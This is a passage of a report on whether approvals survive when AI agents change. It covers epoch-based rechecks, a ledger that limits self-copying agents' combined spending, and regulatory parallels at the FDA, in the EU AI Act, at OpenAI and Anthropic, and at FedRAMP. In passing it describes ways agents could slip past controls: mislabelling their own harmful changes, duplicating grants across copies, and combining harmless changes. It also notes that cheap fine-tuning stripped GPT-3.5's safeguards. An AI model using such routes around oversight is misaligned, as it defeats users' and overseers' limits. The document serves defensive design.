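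The recalculation must also apply to actions already waiting. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, called an epoch, which increases only when the authority changes. In Shajari's example, the system authorises an order under epoch 41 and queues it. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The worker compares the two numbers and rejects the order, which would need a complete new authorisation under epoch 42. A system that reacted only to policy edits could have let the order through, because nobody had edited a policy. As with commit-time authorisation, the check must happen where the action takes effect.

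The tests covered much less than this illustration. Shajari used an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved into conditions that the agent's evidence did not cover. The largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose orders. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, an order authorised under epoch 1 reached the program's gateway after epoch 2 had begun, and the gateway rejected it before contacting the broker.

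The order in that test never waited in a queue, and no real broker took part. The tests also did not include an agent that learned while working. They show that the program follows its declared rules in one field, but not that those rules cover every change that matters.

### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

An agent that rewrites itself may also leave several versions running at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units on payments. It produces two successors, and each stays within the original envelope and ceiling. A monitor that checks them separately allows each one the full 100 units, so together they can spend 200. If every version produced two successors, the tenth generation would have 1,024 agents with a combined limit of 102,400 units.

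The user agreed to 100 units in total, so two successors must not both hold the grant in full. Zhu and Wang propose a central ledger, outside the agents' control, that enforces one limit for the whole family:

units already spent + units still available to all active versions ≤ original grant

If the first agent has used 25 units before it splits, its successors share the other 75, for example 50 and 25. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, only one active version can hold a permission that cannot be divided, such as permission to publish a release.

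When one version replaces another, the new version inherits only what the ledger transfers to it. The ledger first reserves the remaining allowance, which the old version cannot spend while the reservation lasts. Someone not controlled by the proposer must also approve the new version. The ledger then stops the old version and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both able to make payments.

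A rollback creates a new version, even if it restores the same files. Suppose the agent has spent 90 of its 100 units when the developer returns to last week's version. The restored agent can spend at most the remaining 10, and any approvals revoked since then stay revoked. An approval bound only to a hash would not enforce these limits, because the restored files match the old hash.

The ledger records each version's ancestry. If the user revokes an ancestor's authority, the ledger blocks the next action of every descendant, including any copy that was offline at the time. Such a copy can continue only under a new grant from an independent source.

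Zhu and Wang tested the ledger and four simpler rules on 32 cases, of which the system should allow 14 and refuse 18.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| An approval lasts for the whole session | 14 | Allows all 18 violations |
| Any changed byte ends the approval | 18 | Refuses all 14 legitimate changes |
| Revoking a delegation also revokes everything below it | 23 | Misses nine violations, such as weakened controls and reused old versions |
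| Each version has its own fixed ceiling | 29 | Misses duplicated grants and two cases of wrongly inherited authority |
| The ledger | 32 | None |

Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the correct answers and the simplified rival rules, so the ledger's perfect score mainly shows that it works as designed. The simpler rules' mistakes are more informative. A fixed ceiling for each version handles most cases and fails mainly when several versions share a history.

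### Who writes the envelope

The office manager cannot reasonably list every kind of change her agent might undergo. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing a ceiling and leave the choice to product presets, company policy or task-specific rules. A lower ceiling gives a stronger guarantee but interrupts more useful work. Shajari's method requires more preparation, because someone must also record what each piece of evidence covers and which permissions depend on it.

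The harness developer would probably write a standard envelope that an administrator could tighten. That would leave much of the decision to the developer, but a written envelope would at least show users which future changes they were accepting, unlike the trust dialogs that Mindgard criticised.

### Whether a monitor can classify a change

An envelope works only if changes are labelled correctly. If the agent labels its own changes, an attacker who controls it can label a harmful change as harmless. The harness can detect which file has changed but may not be able to determine what the change means. For example, it might label both "This customer prefers short replies" and "copy this customer's invoices to the following address" as new notes.

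Zhang and Zhang suggest checking whether the changed content can influence a protected action. This helps little when an agent reads its notes as instructions, because almost any note might influence such an action. Zhu and Wang avoid this difficulty in their tests by giving the prototype a description of each change's effect, so the prototype only has to apply the right rule.

Even an accurate classifier could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent saves 50 notes a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful notes and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the manager would see about one alert a day, and about one alert in 220 would concern a harmful note.

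Changes that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. For example, the envelope may allow a new software package and, later, a configuration change that together open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main unsolved problem in their model. Before each action, the monitor could work out everything the agent might now be able to do. But no program can do this exactly for an agent that runs arbitrary code, and a cautious estimate would block many harmless actions.

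Envelopes are therefore most useful for changes that leave a clear technical trace, such as a new tool, subagent or model supplier. When the meaning of a note changes, the manager has to rely mainly on the ceiling.

### A new model under an old envelope

New models are hard to fit into an envelope of pre-approved changes. If the envelope excludes them, every upgrade suspends the approval. If it allows "model updates", it covers every model the supplier may release, from a small correction to a system with quite different judgement. A supplier can also replace the model without changing its name, and the monitor may then detect no change to label.

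The ceiling still applies because it limits effects no matter which model chooses the actions. But a new model could misdirect twice as many messages without exceeding the ceiling. A more capable model may also find harmful combinations of permitted actions that nobody considered when setting the ceiling.

A reasonable compromise is to let the grant survive an upgrade to a named version, but to reduce the active authority until there is evidence about the new model. The manager's agent could go back to saving drafts until the supplier or a large customer has tested the new version. Shajari tested a similar response, in which the agent's authority shrank when the program replaced a tested model with one that the evidence did not cover. The paper does not report by how much.

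### What the tests leave open

None of these three proposals has been tested with people doing their ordinary work. Zhu and Wang connected their prototype to two public self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each case the prototype let the new version act and refused the old one. But they made the change to the Darwin Gödel Machine themselves, using the system's own editing tool, and did not run its full self-improvement process.

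Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how often grants survive a change, how often a changed agent then exceeds its original permissions, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to approve again. The last two measures would show whether an envelope saves the manager any prompts.

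## Approval after a change in law: medical devices, AI systems and government computers

Regulators also have to decide whether an altered product is still the one they approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules on this, and its lists of permitted changes work much like transition envelopes.

### The FDA's change control plans

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA finds a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA requires a new submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and before a major change in its intended use. A company that often retrains a device's AI model could therefore have to file a new submission each time.

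In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which exempts a change from a new submission if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. According to FDA slides, the section is in effect and applies to all devices, including those without AI. The FDA also has non-binding guidance on plans for AI devices, and the latest final version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers which changes still need a new submission.

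The previous year's text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the three parts of a plan:

- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the pass marks.
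- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and changing the plan generally requires another submission. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

### One device, two changes

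Cardiac Guidance, made by Caption Health, helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It shows them how to move the probe and records a clip when the image is good enough. The plan cleared by FDA (2025) sets out how the company may retrain the software's algorithms.

1. The company collects new images under the plan's rules and keeps the test images separate.
2. It retrains the model.
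3. It repeats the verification tests and a test of the whole system, using pass marks set in advance.
4. If the new version passes, the company releases it, updates the labelling and notifies users. It does not need to ask the FDA again.

To support mobile screens, the company had to apply for a wider plan, because its 2020 plan covered only ultrasound systems with similar screen sizes. The FDA received the application on 16 December 2024 and cleared it 30 days later. The wider plan includes two new tests. One checks that the device still works for its intended non-expert users, and the other checks that a new screen layout does not interfere with critical tasks.

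The wider plan still limits the device to its approved use in adult patients. A version for children would need a new submission even if it passed every test in the plan.

The company had also gone back to the FDA in 2020, when it had changed the plan but not the software. A copy of that clearance published by Innolitics shows that the 2020 plan required the company to freeze each new model before release and did not allow devices to keep learning during use.

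### Pass marks and how they can slip

A related Caption Health product estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* gives some of the pass marks in its plan. If aᵢ is the software's estimate for patient i and eᵢ is the expert's, the typical error over n patients is

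√( (1/n) × Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ)² )

This error must stay within 9.2 percentage points for the main combinations of views. The version the FDA had already cleared had an error of 7.21 points, so a retrained version could be less accurate and still meet this limit. The plan's other criteria might rule that out.

The plan also limits how often the company may reuse test images and requires a minimum share of new ones. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A model that passed by luck would probably fail on new images.

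Small losses in quality can also add up over several updates. Suppose a patient monitor detects 95% of emergencies and each new version may be up to two percentage points worse than the last. After five updates, the rate could be 85%. FDA avoids this in a hypothetical example by comparing every new version with the original device. Under the same two-point limit, the monitor's rate could not fall below 93%. An agent's harness could likewise compare a tool with the version the user first approved, as well as with the previous version.

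### Changes that fall outside a plan

Other hypothetical cases from FDA show where it draws the line.

| Device | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms and the model passes the planned tests | No |
| Patient monitor | The retrained model can also predict emergencies, and the company wants to advertise this | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | No |
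| Skin-lesion software | Patients use it themselves, instead of their doctors | Yes |
| Ventilator software | The company retrains the model as planned but has to judge it against a different reference standard | Yes |

The skin-lesion software for patients resembles case (e) of the mail example, because the main difference is who uses the software and for what. The ventilator case shows that a change can be on the list and still not be permitted, because the plan required a particular kind of evidence for that change and the company could not produce it.

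### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before releasing the system.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after such a change. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

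This looks like the FDA's approach, but for most high-risk uses outside regulated products the provider does the assessment itself, so no regulator has to approve the list of planned changes first. A provider could write a vague list and rely on it until an authority examined the documents.

Under Article 25, anyone, including a customer, takes on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the office manager's company started using its mail agent to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system without altering any software.

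These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Most systems released before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason to avoid such changes, even those that would make a system safer.

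### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle, so an update does not by itself create a new model in law.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for others.

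The threshold is easy to apply because a company can calculate how much computing power a modification will use before starting it. But computing power is a poor measure of what a modification does. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Such a change would be far below the threshold.

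The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, lets developers of models with systemic risk rely partly on earlier work. Normally they must have independent outside evaluators test a new model. They can skip this for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two. Three conditions then apply to the new model:

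- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in design, abilities, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The rule suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It is less useful for a new flagship model, which usually scores higher than the last one. The third condition also matters for agents, because a model no more capable than its predecessor may still be more dangerous if it has access to more tools.

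### What developers count as a new risk

OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own rules on when a model needs a new safety evaluation. These rules concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers four situations:

- OpenAI plans to release a new frontier model.
- An agent, even one used only inside the company, substantially advances what AI systems can do.
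- The conditions of use change so much that the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples are releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features.
- A small update or a compressed model turns out to be unexpectedly more capable.

The third situation resembles Shajari's test of whether evidence still applies to an agent in changed surroundings. The fourth requires some testing of every update, because OpenAI would otherwise miss the unexpected increase. OpenAI uses automated tests that need few resources, followed by deeper ones where necessary. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may change.

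Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition covered series of small changes, none of which would have triggered an assessment alone.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this rule with risk reports due every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the model affects the latest report. Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, so it has more room for judgement than it did with a fixed multiple.

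### Ongoing authorisation in government

A US federal agency may not run a computer system until a senior official has accepted its risks in an authorisation to operate. Government policy used to require a new authorisation at least every three years. A system could change a great deal in that time, and much of the renewal was paperwork about parts that had not changed.

In 2016 the White House budget office revised its policy, Circular A-130, and directed agencies to move towards ongoing authorisation. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a system first needs an ordinary authorisation and a working monitoring programme. The authorising official then receives regular reports and decides again at agreed intervals, or sooner if something important happens. This includes any significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect the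 system's security or privacy.

In its 2025 standard on significant change notifications, FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, introduced a scheme for reporting changes. The standard sorted changes by type and no longer required approval before each one.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Regular security patches | Nothing |
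| Adaptive | A new model in an already approved AI service, if agency data does not reach any new service | A notice within ten business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that uses agency data in a different way | First plans 30 business days before, final plans ten business days before, and a report afterwards |

Under this scheme, an agency might not learn that its AI service has a new model until the model is already in use. That is reasonable if the main concern is where agency data goes, because the new model runs in the same approved service. But a new model may use the same permissions differently, so late notice is less reasonable when the model can also send messages or change records. The cloud provider decides how to classify each change, although its customers can challenge the decision later.

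The FDA's plans require a change to pass a test before release, while FedRAMP's middle category requires only a notice. A quick notice may be enough for a security patch or a replaced database, because the provider can reverse the change. It may not be enough for a new AI model, because the agency cannot take back an email the model has already sent.

### How far a list of changes works for agents

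Caption Health can measure the effect of retraining before release because its ejection-fraction software has one task, which is to produce a number that an expert can check. The patients in the tests also resemble those the software will be used on. The company planned to have only one version in use in the United States, so doctors would be using the version it had tested.

Some agents come close to this. The supplier of the office manager's agent could write a plan for replacing the model in an agent that only answers customers' questions about deliveries. The plan might require correct delivery dates in 99% of replies and 3,000 test messages to invented customers with no wrong recipients, enough by the rule of three to put the rate of wrong recipients below about 0.1%. If a new model passed, the manager's approval would carry over. The supplier would need a new approval for the agent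 to offer refunds as well.

Such a plan could cover only part of what a general-purpose agent does. The FDA can reject a change that takes a device outside its intended use. If the intended use is "help with office work", almost no change would do that, and no set of tests could represent all the tasks the agent might receive. Attackers make testing harder still by looking for inputs that the tests left out.

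The number of possible combinations is also a problem. If an agent has eight components and each has three versions in circulation, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. The supplier may not have tested the manager's combination, especially if she has added tools from other publishers. A medical device company avoids this by controlling the whole product, or by listing the equipment it has tested the product with.

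The strongest reply to these objections is that a supplier can test the limits around a new model without having to predict everything the model might do, because an effect ceiling holds whichever model chooses the actions. Before each release, for example, the supplier can thoroughly test the program that blocks messages to unknown addresses. A new model could still write a rude or incorrect reply to a customer, but it could not send the price list to an unknown address.

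A supplier could therefore promise in advance that an approval will remain valid for a new model if the limits on the agent's actions pass their tests again and the model passes tests for the particular job. If the supplier can't define the job well enough to test it, only the limits can be tested, and the new model should only produce drafts at first.
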